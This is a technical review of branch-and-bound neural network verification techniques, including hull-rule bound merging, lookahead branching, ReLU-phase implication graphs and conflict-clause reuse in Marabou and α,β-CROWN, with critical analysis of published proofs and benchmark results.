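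A phase fix can provide a constraint in the same way. Zhou, Chavez and colleagues give an example with inputs x1 in [-1, 2] and x2 in [-2, 1] and two ReLUs, whose pre-activations are

- v1 = x1 - 7·x2 + 6, between -2 and 22
- v2 = 5·x1 - x2 - 7, between -13 and 5

Suppose the verifier makes the first ReLU inactive, so that x1 - 7·x2 + 6 ≤ 0. Since x2 is at most 1, x1 can be at most 1, and since x1 is at least -1, x2 must be at least 5/7. Within this smaller box, v2 is at most 5 - 5/7 - 7, or about -2.7, so the second ReLU is inactive as well.

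This method, relaxed clipping, shrinks the input box once and then updates the bounds on all neurons. A slower method, complete clipping, keeps the constraint and uses it directly to optimise the bounds of selected neurons. It finds the exact optimum for one constraint by sorting candidate multipliers, and handles several constraints by adjusting one multiplier at a time. In one comparison, a round took 0.0028 seconds, while the linear programming solver Gurobi took 2.47 seconds even when limited to ten iterations.

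Clipping passes facts down the search tree but not between sibling branches. In the example, the verifier has found that if the first ReLU is inactive, the second is too. This conditional lemma is valid throughout the search, but clipping uses it only below the split where it arose. When the verifier splits the input region instead of the ReLUs, both children inherit the linear constraint found for their parent. On ACAS Xu, where α,β-CROWN splits this way, complete clipping reduced the number of subproblems by 79%.

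Zhou, Chavez and colleagues ran β-CROWN and BICCOS again on their own hardware, with and without clipping:

| Configuration | cifar100-2024 | tinyimagenet-2024 | oval22 | CNN-B-Adv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β-CROWN | 119 | 135 | 20 | 47.0% |
| BICCOS | 121 | 138 | 25 | 51.0% |
| Clipping with β-CROWN | 126 | 140 | 22 | 49.0% |
| Clipping with BICCOS | 131 | 144 | 27 | 51.5% |

On the two large benchmarks, BICCOS verified only two and three more properties than β-CROWN, down from six and five in the 2024 paper. β-CROWN's totals were the same in both papers, so the margins shrank because BICCOS verified fewer properties. β-CROWN's average time on cifar100-2024 fell from 15.5 to 8.2 seconds, which suggests faster hardware or different software, but neither should lower BICCOS's total. So few properties separate the configurations that a change in settings could account for much of the difference.

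Clipping alone gained more than BICCOS alone on both of these benchmarks. Adding BICCOS to clipping verified another five properties on cifar100-2024 and four on tinyimagenet-2024, more than BICCOS added without clipping. This is possibly because tighter bounds on hidden neurons let the verifier refute subproblems with fewer decisions, which gives BICCOS shorter trails to start from.

The advantage of BICCOS is less clear on smaller networks, where a MIP solver can supply cuts. The same experiments combined clipping with MIP cuts on nine benchmarks. Replacing the MIP cuts with BICCOS did not change the number of verified properties on five of them, including oval22 and CNN-B-Adv, and raised verified accuracy by 0.5 to 2.5 percentage points on the other four.

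## Merging the bounds of both branches: the hull rule and lookahead branching

PICID and BICCOS learn from a subproblem only after the verifier has refuted it. But the verifier also computes bounds in branches that remain open, and some of these bounds hold outside those branches. If a neuron stays above some value in both sibling branches, it stays above that value throughout their parent branch.

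### The hull rule

In the example query, y lies in [0.2, 1.25] when h is active and in [0.7, 1.25] when h is inactive. Every input makes h either active or inactive, so y always lies in [0.2, 1.25], the smallest interval that contains both intervals. Interval arithmetic at the root gave only [-0.3, 1.25], which left z unstable. The merged bound shows that z is active for every input in the region, so the verifier never has to split on it.

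In general, suppose the verifier splits on a ReLU with pre-activation v, and let w be the pre-activation of any neuron. If w lies in [l₁, u₁] whenever v ≥ 0, and in [l₂, u₂] whenever v ≤ 0, then for every input

min(l₁, l₂) ≤ w ≤ max(u₁, u₂).

To prove this, take any input. Its v is either at least zero or at most zero. In the first case, l₁ ≤ w ≤ u₁, so w is at least the smaller of l₁ and l₂ and at most the larger of u₁ and u₂. The second case works the same way with l₂ and u₂. An input with v = 0 belongs to both branches, which doesn't affect the proof.

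The hull rule is the dilemma rule applied to intervals. The proof doesn't depend on how the verifier computes the bounds, so the verifier could use a linear program in one branch and interval arithmetic in the other. The proof doesn't depend on ReLUs either, so the rule also works when the verifier cuts the input region in half.

Merging improves on the root bound here because neither branch allows h and g to both be 1. The merged bound of 0.2 refutes the original query, since a counterexample needs z to be at most 0.1. If the last layer has k neurons like p, merging takes two bound computations at the root, while an unlucky search would repeat the same argument in 2^k branches.

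The rule keeps only the weaker of each pair of bounds, so it can lose a lot of information. The merge discards the bound y ≥ 0.7 from the branch where h is inactive. It also loses everything the branches established about g. The pre-activation of g lies in [-1, 0] when h is active and in [0, 1] when h is inactive, so the merged interval is [-1, 1], which the verifier already had. Each branch fixes the phase of g, but the two phases are opposite. A conditional lemma such as "if h is active, then g is inactive" would keep that information.

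### Which bound to keep

Davis and colleagues state the rule correctly in their theorem on phase fixing, and their algorithm also takes the smaller lower bound and the larger upper bound. Their proof sketch, however, reverses the rule and concludes that the "maximum lower bound and minimum upper bound" of the two subproblems are valid.

In the example, the larger lower bound is 0.7, but y is 0.2 at x = 1, t = -1. A verifier that followed the proof sketch would make the same mistake as one that copied the bound from h's inactive branch into its active branch. The larger lower bound is guaranteed only for inputs in both branches, where the pre-activation is exactly zero.

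The mistake may come from another step of the same algorithm, where taking the larger lower bound is right. The algorithm tries several candidate splits and gets one merged interval from each. Splitting on p gives y in [-0.3, 1.25], and splitting on h gives y in [0.2, 1.25]. Both intervals hold for every input, so the verifier can intersect them and keep the tighter bound on each side. It can't do this with the two phases of a single ReLU, because the bounds from each phase hold only for inputs in that phase.

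### Deeper splits, refuted branches and subtrees

The verifier can split again within each branch before it merges. In the example, splitting on p alone gains nothing, because the lower bound on y is -0.3 under both phases. If the verifier then splits on h under each phase of p, it gets four cases:

| Case | Bounds on y |
|---|---|
| p active, h active | [0.2, 1.25] |
| p active, h inactive | [0.7, 1.25] |
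| p inactive, h active | [0.2, 1.2] |
| p inactive, h inactive | [0.7, 1.2] |

Merging all four cases gives [0.2, 1.25] again. The second split doesn't have to be on the same ReLU in both branches, but the verifier has to cover both phases of whichever ReLU it chooses. If it ran out of time and merged only the two cases with h inactive, it would get the false bound of 0.7. It can use the bounds from the level above for any case it doesn't finish, because they still hold there.

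The verifier can leave a refuted case out of the merge, because that case contains no counterexample. With the threshold at 0.3, the verifier refutes "h inactive" because y is at least 0.7 in that case. The merged interval for x is then [0, 1] instead of [-1, 1]. Like the clause "h is active", this tighter interval holds for every counterexample but not for the network in general, so the verifier can't reuse it in an unrelated query.

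Keeping the refuted case in the merge is also sound, and only makes the result looser. If the verifier keeps it, and the bounds in both branches come from the network and the input region alone, the merged bounds remain facts about the network. If the verifier refutes every case, it has nothing to merge and has refuted the subproblem it was splitting.

Merged bounds can also depend on the decisions above the split. If the verifier has already assumed that h is inactive, merging the two phases of p gives y in [0.7, 1.25], which still depends on that assumption. Davis and colleagues correctly describe their merged bounds as sound at the current search level. The bounds are global, as the proof sketch calls them, only when the verifier merges at the root. Their Marabou experiments used the method on the top five levels of the search tree. A full tree has 31 nodes on those levels, and only the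 bounds merged at the root hold throughout the search.

### Looser bounds are still sound

Davis and colleagues used merged bounds to fix phases in Marabou but not in α,β-CROWN. They write that phase fixing is unsound with CROWN or α-CROWN, because a tighter bound on one neuron can make these methods compute a looser bound on another. Twelve days after their paper appeared, Davis and one of these colleagues, Wu, published a proof that merging is sound with any sound bounding procedure. They also used merging in α,β-CROWN with bounds from α-CROWN, and it tightened about one bound for every three or four neurons they probed.

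The loosening does occur, because the slope of CROWN's lower line for an unstable ReLU jumps between 1 and 0 depending on the interval for its pre-activation v. CROWN uses the line ReLU(v) ≥ v if the interval reaches further above zero than below it, and ReLU(v) ≥ 0 otherwise.

The neuron w = ReLU(v) - v is zero when v is positive and -v when v is negative, so its true minimum is zero.

- If v lies in [-1, 1.1], the slope is 1 and w ≥ v - v = 0.
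- If v lies in [-1, 0.9], the slope is 0 and w ≥ 0 - v ≥ -0.9.

Tightening the upper bound on v from 1.1 to 0.9 has lowered the bound on w from 0 to -0.9. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) gives a similar example with a single ReLU. CROWN's lower bound on the ReLU's output is 0 for inputs in [-3, 2] but -1 for inputs in the subinterval [-1, 2].

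The looser bound is still true, because a value that never falls below zero also never falls below -0.9. CROWN therefore remains sound. It is not monotone, since a smaller input interval can give a wider output interval, but the proof of the hull rule uses only soundness.

The theorem that Davis and colleagues prove contains two claims, which may explain the disagreement. The first is that the merged bounds are at least as tight as the bounds before the split. The second is that a ReLU is active if its merged lower bound is at least zero, and inactive if its merged upper bound is at most zero. The first claim requires monotonicity and can fail with CROWN, while the second follows from soundness alone.

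Suppose v lies in [-1, 1.1] before a split, in [-1, 0.9] in one branch and in [-0.5, 1.1] in the other. CROWN's lower bound on w is 0 before the split, and -0.9 and 0 in the two branches, so the merged bound is -0.9, which is looser than the original. If a later ReLU has the pre-activation w + 0.5, the original bound proves that this ReLU is active, but the merged bound proves only that its pre-activation is at least -0.4. A verifier that replaced the original bound with the merged one could no longer fix this ReLU as active and might search for longer. It still couldn't fix a ReLU to the wrong phase, because that would require a false bound in at least one branch.

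The verifier can avoid even this loss by intersecting the merged interval with the old one. Both intervals contain every possible value of w, so the verifier can keep the lower bound of 0. The algorithm of Davis and colleagues would only need to include the existing bounds when it combines the results of the different candidates.

*Beta-CROWN* (2021) states that CROWN's lower bound is valid for any slope between 0 and 1, so the argument still holds when α-CROWN optimises the slopes. With v in [-1, 0.9], a slope of α gives w ≥ -0.9(1 - α). Gradient ascent can raise this bound to 0 by moving α to 1. If it stops early at α = 0.8, the bound is -0.18, which is looser but still valid.

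Reusing the upper line of a ReLU relaxation from one branch in the other would be unsound, because the line depends on the interval for v. For [-1, 0.9] the line is 0.9(v + 1)/1.9. At v = 1.1, which is possible in the sibling branch, it gives about 0.99, less than the ReLU's actual output of 1.1. A slope found in one branch is valid in the other, so the verifier can start α-CROWN with it, but it has to compute the upper lines again.

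Loosening doesn't make phase fixing unsound, so leaving phase fixing out of α,β-CROWN was unnecessary, and this objection doesn't undermine the Marabou results. If loosening did make it unsound, the Marabou experiments would also be in doubt, unless Davis and colleagues had turned off Marabou's default analysis, which is DeepPoly/CROWN according to Wu and colleagues.

### Choosing a split by lookahead

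To merge bounds, a verifier has to compute them for both phases of a ReLU. Lookahead branching already does this to find out how useful a split would be before committing to it.

Most branching heuristics rely on a quick estimate. BaBSR scores each unstable ReLU using its bounds and the biases around it. Marabou's pseudo-impact heuristic estimates how much a split would affect the current solution's total violation of the ReLU constraints. These estimates can miss effects that appear only after further splits. A poor choice near the root adds the most work, because everything below it is searched twice.

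α,β-CROWN's default heuristic, filtered smart branching (FSB), goes further. It uses BaBSR to make a shortlist and simulates one split on each candidate. Davis and colleagues generalise this to several levels. Their Marabou version works as follows:

1. Shortlist ten unstable ReLUs.
2. For each one, save the solver's state and assume that the ReLU is active. Propagate bounds, choose a second ReLU with an ordinary heuristic, and propagate again under each of its phases. Do the same with the first ReLU inactive, then restore the saved state.
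3. Score each candidate by how many other ReLUs these simulated splits fixed.
4. Merge the bounds from the four cases for each candidate, and intersect the results across candidates.
5. Split on the candidate with the highest score, and keep the merged bounds.

Each candidate takes six rounds of bound propagation, two after the first split and four after the second, so one decision takes 60 rounds. Davis and colleagues therefore use lookahead only near the top of the tree and then return to the ordinary heuristic.

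Splits that help in both branches score higher. If a split fixes a ReLUs in one branch and b in the other, its score is ab/(a + b + 1). Fixing five in each branch gives about 2.3, while fixing nine in one and one in the other gives about 0.8. A split that fixes 20 ReLUs in one branch and none in the other scores zero, the same as a split that fixes nothing. At depth two, the algorithm first applies the formula to the second split, then combines those scores in the same way.

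The formula for the shortlist seems to contain an error. It is meant to pick the ReLUs whose phase is most uncertain, and it scores a ReLU with bounds l and u by the larger of u/l and l/u. Both ratios are negative for an unstable ReLU. Bounds of [-1, 1] score -1, and bounds of [-1, 10] score -0.1. Choosing the highest scores therefore selects the ReLUs with the most lopsided bounds, which are closest to having a fixed phase. The code may differ from the printed formula.

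The α,β-CROWN version shortlists 15 ReLUs with BaBSR and scores each by how much splitting it improves the bounds. It runs for the first five rounds of the search, which then switches to FSB.

### More solved queries, mostly on one benchmark

In the Marabou experiments, each query had 30 minutes, four CPU cores and 32 GB of memory. Davis and colleagues tested lookahead with two ordinary heuristics, which also served as the baselines. The table gives the number of solved queries.

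| Benchmark | Queries | BaBSR | BaBSR with lookahead | Pseudo-impact | Pseudo-impact with lookahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAP | 235 | 30 | 47 | 19 | 24 |
| NN4Sys | 120 | 80 | 80 | 82 | 94 |
| MNIST, 20 layers of 20 | 500 | 183 | 192 | 130 | 141 |
| MNIST, 2 layers of 256 | 500 | 370 | 369 | 405 | 407 |
| MNIST, 4 layers of 256 | 500 | 281 | 286 | 298 | 295 |
| MNIST, 6 layers of 256 | 500 | 248 | 254 | 240 | 240 |

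The abstract's figure of up to 57% more solved instances comes from NAP with BaBSR, where the number rose from 30 to 47. Over all six sets, lookahead added 36 solved queries (3%) to BaBSR's total of 1,192 and 27 (2%) to pseudo-impact's total of 1,174.

Lookahead slows down easy queries. On one NAP query, the time rose from 0.22 to 2.48 seconds, almost all of it spent on lookahead. On a hard NN4Sys query, lookahead took 7 seconds, but the total time fell from 538 to 66 seconds.

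### What merging contributed

The July 2026 version of the paper includes an ablation on NAP and NN4Sys, with BaBSR as the ordinary heuristic. One configuration uses lookahead to choose splits but doesn't use the merged bounds to fix any phases.

| Configuration | NAP solved | NAP average time (seconds) | NN4Sys solved | NN4Sys average time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BaBSR alone | 30 | 29.0 | 80 | 127.1 |
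| Lookahead without phase fixing | 47 | 3.3 | 80 | 147.6 |
| Lookahead with phase fixing | 47 | 3.7 | 80 | 114.9 |

On NAP, phase fixing did not change the number of solved queries, so the whole gain of 17 comes from choosing different splits. The headline figure of 57% is therefore not evidence that merging helps.

The result is fragile even as evidence about branching. The same ablation varied a setting that the paper calls lookahead depth. This seems to mean the number of levels that use lookahead, because the main experiments simulated two splits on each of the top five levels and their results match the row for depth 5. With four or six levels, Marabou solved 36 queries instead of 47, and there is no obvious reason why five should be so much better than both. Every configuration beat BaBSR's 30, so a gain of about six queries looks more dependable than a gain of 17.

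NAP may also be a poor test of merging. If it is the same set as the 235 queries in the 2025 PICID paper, most of its queries are SAT, since NeuralSAT's attack found counterexamples for 188 of them. On a SAT query, the verifier mainly needs to reach a branch with a counterexample early, so tighter bounds help less than a lucky order of splits.

The result is reversed on NN4Sys, where lookahead was slower than BaBSR alone without phase fixing (147.6 seconds against 127.1) but faster with it (114.9 seconds). The new splits saved less time than they took to choose, so merging accounts for all of the improvement over BaBSR. This is the clearest evidence in the paper that merged bounds save work.

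But it is a single comparison of averages over 80 queries. The difference of 33 seconds per query totals about 2,600 seconds, and two hard queries could account for all of it, since the limit is 1,800 seconds per query. Other results support a real effect. Most of the other lookahead configurations also solved 80 queries with phase fixing, in 118 to 125 seconds on average, so changing the other settings moved the average much less than removing phase fixing did. The ablation also covers only merged bounds that fix a phase. Merging can tighten a neuron's bounds without fixing its phase, and the verifier may benefit from that too.

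Lookahead's largest gain on NN4Sys was with pseudo-impact, where it raised the number of solved queries from 82 to 94. Merging may have contributed, since it helped with BaBSR on the same benchmark, but the ablation doesn't include pseudo-impact or the MNIST networks.

Davis and colleagues did not use phase fixing in α,β-CROWN, so any gain there must come from the choice of splits. On UNSAT queries that needed branch-and-bound, lookahead solved 413 across six networks and FSB solved 411. Lookahead's average time was lower on all six, by 8% to 22%. These percentages are calculated from the average times in the paper. The paper's speed-up column gives different values for five of the six networks, and three of those values match other rows, so they may have been misplaced.

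Most of this gain came from the top of the tree. When α,β-CROWN used lookahead in only the first round, it solved as many queries as with five rounds, and on most networks it kept more than half of the time savings.

These results separate the effect of merging from that of branching fairly well, at least for the benchmarks with an ablation. Merging takes almost no extra computation in a verifier that already uses lookahead, because the verifier needs the bounds for its scores. It would take more in ordinary α,β-CROWN, even though FSB also simulates both phases of each candidate. α,β-CROWN normally doesn't update its hidden-layer bounds after a split, so it would have to recompute them in both branches before there was much to merge.

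## An implication graph of ReLU phases built by probing

Lookahead branching produces merged bounds as a by-product of choosing a split. Davis and Wu's July 2026 verifier instead simulates splits only to derive lemmas, and leaves the choice of the next split to the existing heuristic. Besides merged bounds, it keeps conditional lemmas such as "if h is active, then g is inactive", which the hull rule discards. These conditional lemmas form an implication graph with one vertex for each phase of each unstable ReLU and an edge wherever one phase forces another.

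### Two probes for every unstable ReLU

Before the search starts, the verifier goes through all the unstable ReLUs and does the following for each of their phases:

1. Impose the phase and tighten the bounds on the other neurons.
2. If the bounds exclude a counterexample, record the opposite phase as a unit lemma.
3. Otherwise, add an edge to every phase that the new bounds force on another unstable ReLU.
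4. Undo the phase fix.

With n unstable ReLUs, this takes 2n probes, so each probe has to be quick. In Marabou, a probe is one DeepPoly pass followed by a feasibility check limited to 400 simplex steps. In α,β-CROWN, it is one α-CROWN pass that reuses slopes the verifier has already optimised.

The example query has four ReLUs, so it takes eight probes. With the threshold at 0.3, they give:

| Phase fix | Resulting bounds | Lemma |
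|---|---|---|
| h active | g is zero, y is at least 0.2 | edges to "g inactive" and "z active" |
| h inactive | y is at least 0.7, so no counterexample | unit lemma "h active" |
| g active | h is zero, y is at least 0.7, so no counterexample | unit lemma "g inactive" |
| g inactive | y is at least 0.2 | edge to "z active" |
| p active or p inactive | y may still be as low as -0.3 | none |
| z active or z inactive | no change to h, g or p | none |

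The probes of z find nothing because forward interval arithmetic carries information only from earlier layers to later ones. The graph still shows that z is active, since h must be active and "h active" implies "z active". Only p remains to be split.

Each edge also implies its contrapositive. If "h active" forces "z active", then "z inactive" forces "h inactive". The verifier stores both implications as a single clause, "h is inactive or z is active". Contrapositives give the verifier some of the backward reasoning that the bounding pass lacks.

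The same probes provide hull bounds, because they give the verifier bounds for both phases of every unstable ReLU. The verifier uses the hull bounds to tighten the bounds at the root, including those on neurons that stay unstable, which the graph's edges can't represent.

### An input can be in both phases

Davis and Wu prove that the edges are sound if the bounds are, but their proof assumes that no input puts a ReLU in both phases at once. This assumption fails when a pre-activation is exactly zero and both branches of the split include zero.

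Suppose the pre-activation of a ReLU k is the output of ReLU i minus the output of ReLU j. This difference is never positive when i is inactive and never negative when j is inactive. A verifier might therefore record that k is inactive whenever i is inactive, and that k is active whenever j is inactive. The SAT solver would then rule out the case where i and j are both inactive, although this case is possible and makes the pre-activation of k zero. If the only counterexamples lie in that region, the verifier wrongly returns UNSAT.

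Plain branch-and-bound doesn't have this problem, because a ReLU outputs zero in either phase when its pre-activation is zero. An implication graph can avoid it by counting a ReLU as active only when its lower bound is strictly above zero. Davis and colleagues use that definition in the background section of the lookahead paper, but their theorem on phase fixing also accepts a lower bound of exactly zero. Exact ties should be rare in trained networks, whose biases are seldom exactly zero.

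### Checking a subproblem against the graph

Consider another network with four unstable ReLUs, a, b, c and d. Probing has found two edges:

- "a active" forces "b inactive"
- "c active" forces "b active"

Suppose the search reaches a subproblem with the trail "d active, a active, c active". Before computing any bounds, the verifier gives these phases and the graph's clauses to a SAT solver (CaDiCaL, as in PICID). The first edge makes b inactive and the second makes it active, so the solver finds a contradiction and the verifier closes the subproblem. The same two edges rule out a and c both being active in the sibling branch, where d is inactive.

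Davis and Wu call this check SAT closure. It is sound because every clause holds for every counterexample, so a trail that contradicts the clauses cannot contain a counterexample. The check takes far less time than a bounding pass.

If the solver finds no contradiction, the verifier imposes any phases that the graph forces. In the example, as soon as the verifier made a active, the graph would force b to be inactive and, by the contrapositive of the second edge, c to be inactive too. The verifier would then not need to split on c, so it would never create the contradictory subproblem.

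If the verifier always imposes the forced phases, the unit lemmas and edges of any implication graph can close a new subproblem in only two situations. Either the latest decision contradicts the graph by itself, which the solver could have found at the root, or the bounds have fixed some ReLU to a phase that the graph forbids. Longer conflict clauses, which the verifier adds later, can cause other contradictions. Most of the graph's benefit should therefore come from splits that the verifier avoids, which a count of closed subproblems would not include.

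### Probing again at the root

Davis and Wu repeat the whole sweep during the search, once the verifier has established new phases. They wait until no branching decision is in force, so that the new lemmas hold in every branch.

The verifier could also probe deeper in the tree if it attached the branch's decisions to each result as conditions. For example, if it refuted "d active" in the branch where a is active, it could record "a is inactive or d is inactive". Davis and Wu don't do this, so the graph misses implications that appear only below a split.

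A clause-learning solver like the one in PICID regularly returns to the root, for instance when it learns a unit lemma. In α,β-CROWN, however, every subproblem still open after the first split has at least one decision on its trail. α,β-CROWN could run a separate sweep on the whole query, but the paper doesn't explain when or how often α,β-CROWN probes again.

### Shortening a conflict clause in three stages

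When the verifier refutes a subproblem, PICID or BICCOS derives a conflict clause as before. Davis and Wu then try to shorten the clause, a step SAT researchers call vivification. Suppose the clause rules out a, b and c all being inactive while d is active.

The verifier drops any phase fix that follows from the others in the graph. By the contrapositive of the second edge, "b inactive" forces "c inactive", so the verifier drops "c inactive" and keeps the other three phase fixes.

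*Extracting a core with the SAT solver.* The verifier passes the remaining phase fixes to the SAT solver as assumptions. If they contradict the stored clauses, the solver returns the assumptions it used, which form a shorter conflict. In this example the phase fixes are consistent with the clauses, so this stage changes nothing. If the conflict had contained both "a active" and "c active", the solver would have returned just those two. A contradiction found through edges alone never needs more than two phase fixes, because each forced phase follows from a single earlier one.

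The verifier sorts the remaining phase fixes by how much each tightened the bounds when first probed, then adds them back one at a time until the bounds exclude a counterexample. Suppose the order is d, b, a, and the bounds don't exclude a counterexample with only d active. The verifier then makes b inactive, and the graph adds "c inactive" without any further condition. If the bounds now exclude a counterexample, the verifier stops before it reaches a. The resulting clause is "b is active or d is inactive", which gives the graph a new edge from "d active" to "b active".

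Only this last stage can exclude phase combinations that the stored clauses and the original conflict clause didn't already exclude together. Dropping "c inactive" in the first stage still makes the clause easier to use. If a is inactive and d is active, the three-literal clause immediately makes b active. The original clause leaves both b and c open, and the solver needs another step to derive that b must be active whichever phase c has.

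The core stage should rarely find anything, because the verifier checks the trail against the clauses before it computes bounds. The phase fixes can contradict the clauses only if the verifier has added clauses since that check. This could happen in α,β-CROWN, which processes many subproblems at once.

A clause that survives all three stages unchanged is not necessarily minimal with respect to the bounding method, although Davis and Wu call it "certified minimal". The last stage tests only prefixes of one ordering. For a clause with three phase fixes in the order d, b, a, it tests d, then d and b, then all three. It never tests b and a without d, though those two might be enough for a refutation.

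The verifier adds the shortened clause to the SAT formula. If only one phase fix remains, its opposite is a new unit lemma, which can trigger another round of probing.

### Marabou: more refutations, fewer counterexamples on SafeNLP

Davis and Wu added all of this to Marabou with PICID and compared it with PICID alone. Each query had 20 minutes, four CPU cores and 32 GB of memory. The averages in the table are for UNSAT queries.

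| Benchmark | Configuration | UNSAT | SAT | Timeouts | Average time (seconds) | Average subproblems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | PICID | 99 | 24 | 40 | 142.2 | 1,724 |
| ACAS Xu | with probing | 124 | 24 | 15 | 75.6 | 795 |
| MNIST | PICID | 102 | 27 | 122 | 12.8 | 16.0 |
| MNIST | with probing | 137 | 29 | 85 | 37.7 | 13.3 |
| SafeNLP | PICID | 242 | 596 | 238 | 42.5 | 3,983 |
| SafeNLP | with probing | 266 | 575 | 235 | 25.9 | 2,309 |

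The number of refuted queries rose by 25% on ACAS Xu, 34% on MNIST and 10% on SafeNLP. The baseline looks reasonable, since PICID refuted 95 queries on ACAS Xu and 246 on SafeNLP in its own evaluation, which used one core but longer time limits.

Each configuration's average time probably includes only the queries it solved, so the averages cover different sets of queries. If so, the improvement on ACAS Xu and SafeNLP is more convincing, because the average fell even though the larger set included queries that PICID could not finish. On MNIST, the longer average time may just reflect the harder queries in the larger set.

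On SafeNLP, the verifier found 21 fewer counterexamples, so it solved only three more queries in total. Davis and Wu explain that the lemmas change the order in which the verifier explores subproblems, which can by chance delay finding a counterexample. The average time for SAT queries on ACAS Xu also rose from 53 to 116 seconds, though the verifier solved the same number. A false lemma could produce a similar pattern on SafeNLP by turning SAT answers into UNSAT ones. Comparing the two configurations' answers query by query would rule this out, but the paper reports no such comparison.

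Probing took 2.6% of the total running time on ACAS Xu, less than 0.1% on SafeNLP and 19.2% on MNIST. The median MNIST query needed 38 seconds of probing, but the slowest needed 492 seconds, about 40% of the time limit. These figures cover only the initial and repeated sweeps, so they seem to exclude the bounding passes for vivification.

Part of the gain may have another explanation. The 2025 version of PICID could not use Marabou's linear relaxation, and Davis and Wu don't say whether their baseline did. If it didn't, the probes gave the verifier its first DeepPoly bounds, and a single ordinary DeepPoly pass at the root might have produced some of the same improvement.

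### α,β-CROWN: small gains over a weak baseline

The α,β-CROWN experiments used one A100 GPU and 96 CPU cores per benchmark, with BICCOS as the baseline. An attack found every known counterexample before the search began, so only the UNSAT results can differ. Each cell shows the result for BICCOS alone, then for BICCOS with probing.

| Benchmark | Time limit (seconds) | UNSAT | Average time (seconds) | Average subproblems |
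|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR CNN-A-Adv | 200 | 91 → 92 | 5.1 → 4.3 | 2,447 → 1,583 |
| CIFAR CNN-A-Mix | 200 | 88 → 90 | 13.3 → 10.1 | 4,434 → 2,713 |
| CIFAR CNN-B-Adv | 350 | 95 → 97 | 17.9 → 16.1 | 9,096 → 2,652 |
| TinyImageNet | 360 | 131 → 135 | 31.0 → 30.0 | 1,684 → 1,763 |

On CNN-B-Adv, the average number of subproblems fell by 71%, but the average time fell by only 10%. Probing took about four seconds per query, which offset part of the time saved. A GPU also processes subproblems in large batches, so removing some from a batch may save little time. On TinyImageNet, the number of subproblems rose by 5%, possibly because the four additional queries were hard.

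Probing took 0.2% of the running time on CNN-A-Adv, 0.4% on CNN-A-Mix, 2% on CNN-B-Adv and 6% on TinyImageNet. Probing is much faster on a GPU. α,β-CROWN, which uses one, took roughly two milliseconds per neuron on CNN-B-Adv, while Marabou took roughly 0.4 seconds per neuron on MNIST.

These gains are smaller than the gap between the baseline and BICCOS's published results. Zhou and colleagues reported 98, 97 and 109 verified properties on the three CIFAR networks (calculated from percentages) and 140 on TinyImageNet. The query sets appear to be the same, because the number of queries without a known counterexample matches on all four benchmarks. Even with probing, Davis and Wu's verifier verified five to 12 fewer properties per benchmark than the published results, despite a longer time limit on CNN-B-Adv. On CNN-A-Adv and CNN-B-Adv, their BICCOS baseline solved the same number of queries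 as β-CROWN had solved without cuts in 2024.

The published BICCOS results come from the automatic version, which can also use cuts from a MIP solver, and were run on different hardware, so the lower baseline here doesn't necessarily mean the experiment was flawed. But probing may partly make up for the lack of something that a better-configured BICCOS already has, so adding it to the published version might not give the same gains.

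### How often each component succeeded

The paper's appendix counts how often each component ran and succeeded. The table gives per-query averages over the queries where the component was active. The second column gives the number of queries where vivification was active.

| Benchmark | Queries with vivification | Clauses tried / shortened | Subproblems checked / closed by the SAT solver | Neurons probed / bounds tightened by merging |
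|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 27 | 18.5 / 17.7 | 729 / 8.0 | 182 / 733 |
| MNIST | 16 | 15.5 / 14.4 | 854 / 6.7 | 353 / 1,022 |
| SafeNLP | 61 | 27.3 / 26.3 | 211 / 1.5 | 105 / 3.0 |
| CIFAR CNN-A-Adv | 20 | 364 / 81 | 796 / 47 | 863 / 214 |
| CIFAR CNN-A-Mix | 43 | 293 / 86 | 1,673 / 64 | 1,239 / 321 |
| CIFAR CNN-B-Adv | 74 | 325 / 51 | 5,279 / 89 | 2,286 / 721 |
| TinyImageNet | 84 | 271 / 128 | 1,040 / 69 | 1,700 / 590 |

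A success in this table may save a lot of computation or none. Closing a subproblem near the root may avoid thousands of others, while closing one at the bottom of the tree saves a single bound computation. A clause counts as shortened whether it loses one literal or ten, and a tighter bound may never contribute to a refutation. Measuring the savings would require a run with the component switched off, which the paper does not include. It also gives no counts for repeated probing.

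Davis and Wu conclude from the last column that merging tightens 25% to 35% of the unstable neurons in α,β-CROWN. But the ratio is the number of tightened bounds per probed neuron, and probing one neuron can tighten several bounds, so the share of neurons with tighter bounds could be lower.

On MNIST, vivification was active on only 16 queries, so it can't explain all 35 additional refutations. If the 102 queries that PICID already refuted needed as many subproblems as before, the other 35 needed only about five each. This suggests that the gains came more from tighter bounds at the root, produced by merging or by DeepPoly itself, than from lemmas carried between branches.

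SafeNLP is better evidence for the lemmas, because merging could hardly help there. Its networks have a single hidden layer, so every hidden pre-activation is a linear function of the inputs, and interval arithmetic gives its exact range over the input box. Splitting the box in two and merging the results can't shrink that range unless the verifier refutes one of the halves. Merging tightened only three bounds per query, yet the verifier refuted 24 more queries and the average number of subproblems fell by 42%. The shortened clauses and the graph are the most likely reasons, though the results don't separate their effect from that of a luckier order of splits.

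The paper doesn't link to any code, and no later version or independent replication seems to have appeared by early October 2026.

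## Carrying conflicts between input regions, workers and queries

The lemmas described so far last only as long as one query, but many applications need a long series of similar queries. For example, to find the largest perturbation that leaves a classifier's answer unchanged, a program repeatedly queries the verifier about the same network and image, changing only the radius. Verifiers normally start each query from scratch. Elsaleh and colleagues extended Marabou to keep conflict clauses from one query to the next.

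### Why a clause survives refinement

Conflict clauses from a query remain valid for any refinement of it. A refinement uses the same network and can only narrow the input region and the set of forbidden outputs. Every counterexample to the refinement is therefore also a counterexample to the original query. If no counterexample to the original query satisfies all the phase fixes in a set U, then no counterexample to the refinement does either.

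The proof works because a ReLU's phase depends only on the network and the input. Inheriting clauses is useful only when the first query ended with a counterexample or a timeout, because if that query is UNSAT, every refinement of it is UNSAT too and the verifier doesn't need to run again. In both useful cases the search is usually incomplete, with some branches refuted and others never explored.

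### How Marabou uses inherited clauses

At the start of a query, the program loads the clauses from selected earlier queries into a fresh copy of CaDiCaL. At each subproblem, it then does the following:

1. Compute bounds. If they exclude a counterexample, close the subproblem and store a conflict clause.
2. Otherwise, give CaDiCaL every phase fixed so far, whether by a decision or by the bounds.
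3. If these phases contradict the clauses, close the subproblem.
4. If they don't, impose any further phases that the clauses force, then choose the next split.

Davis and Wu check the clauses before computing bounds, so they skip a bounding pass whenever they find a contradiction. Here the check comes after the bounding pass, so a contradiction avoids only the work on the branches below the subproblem.

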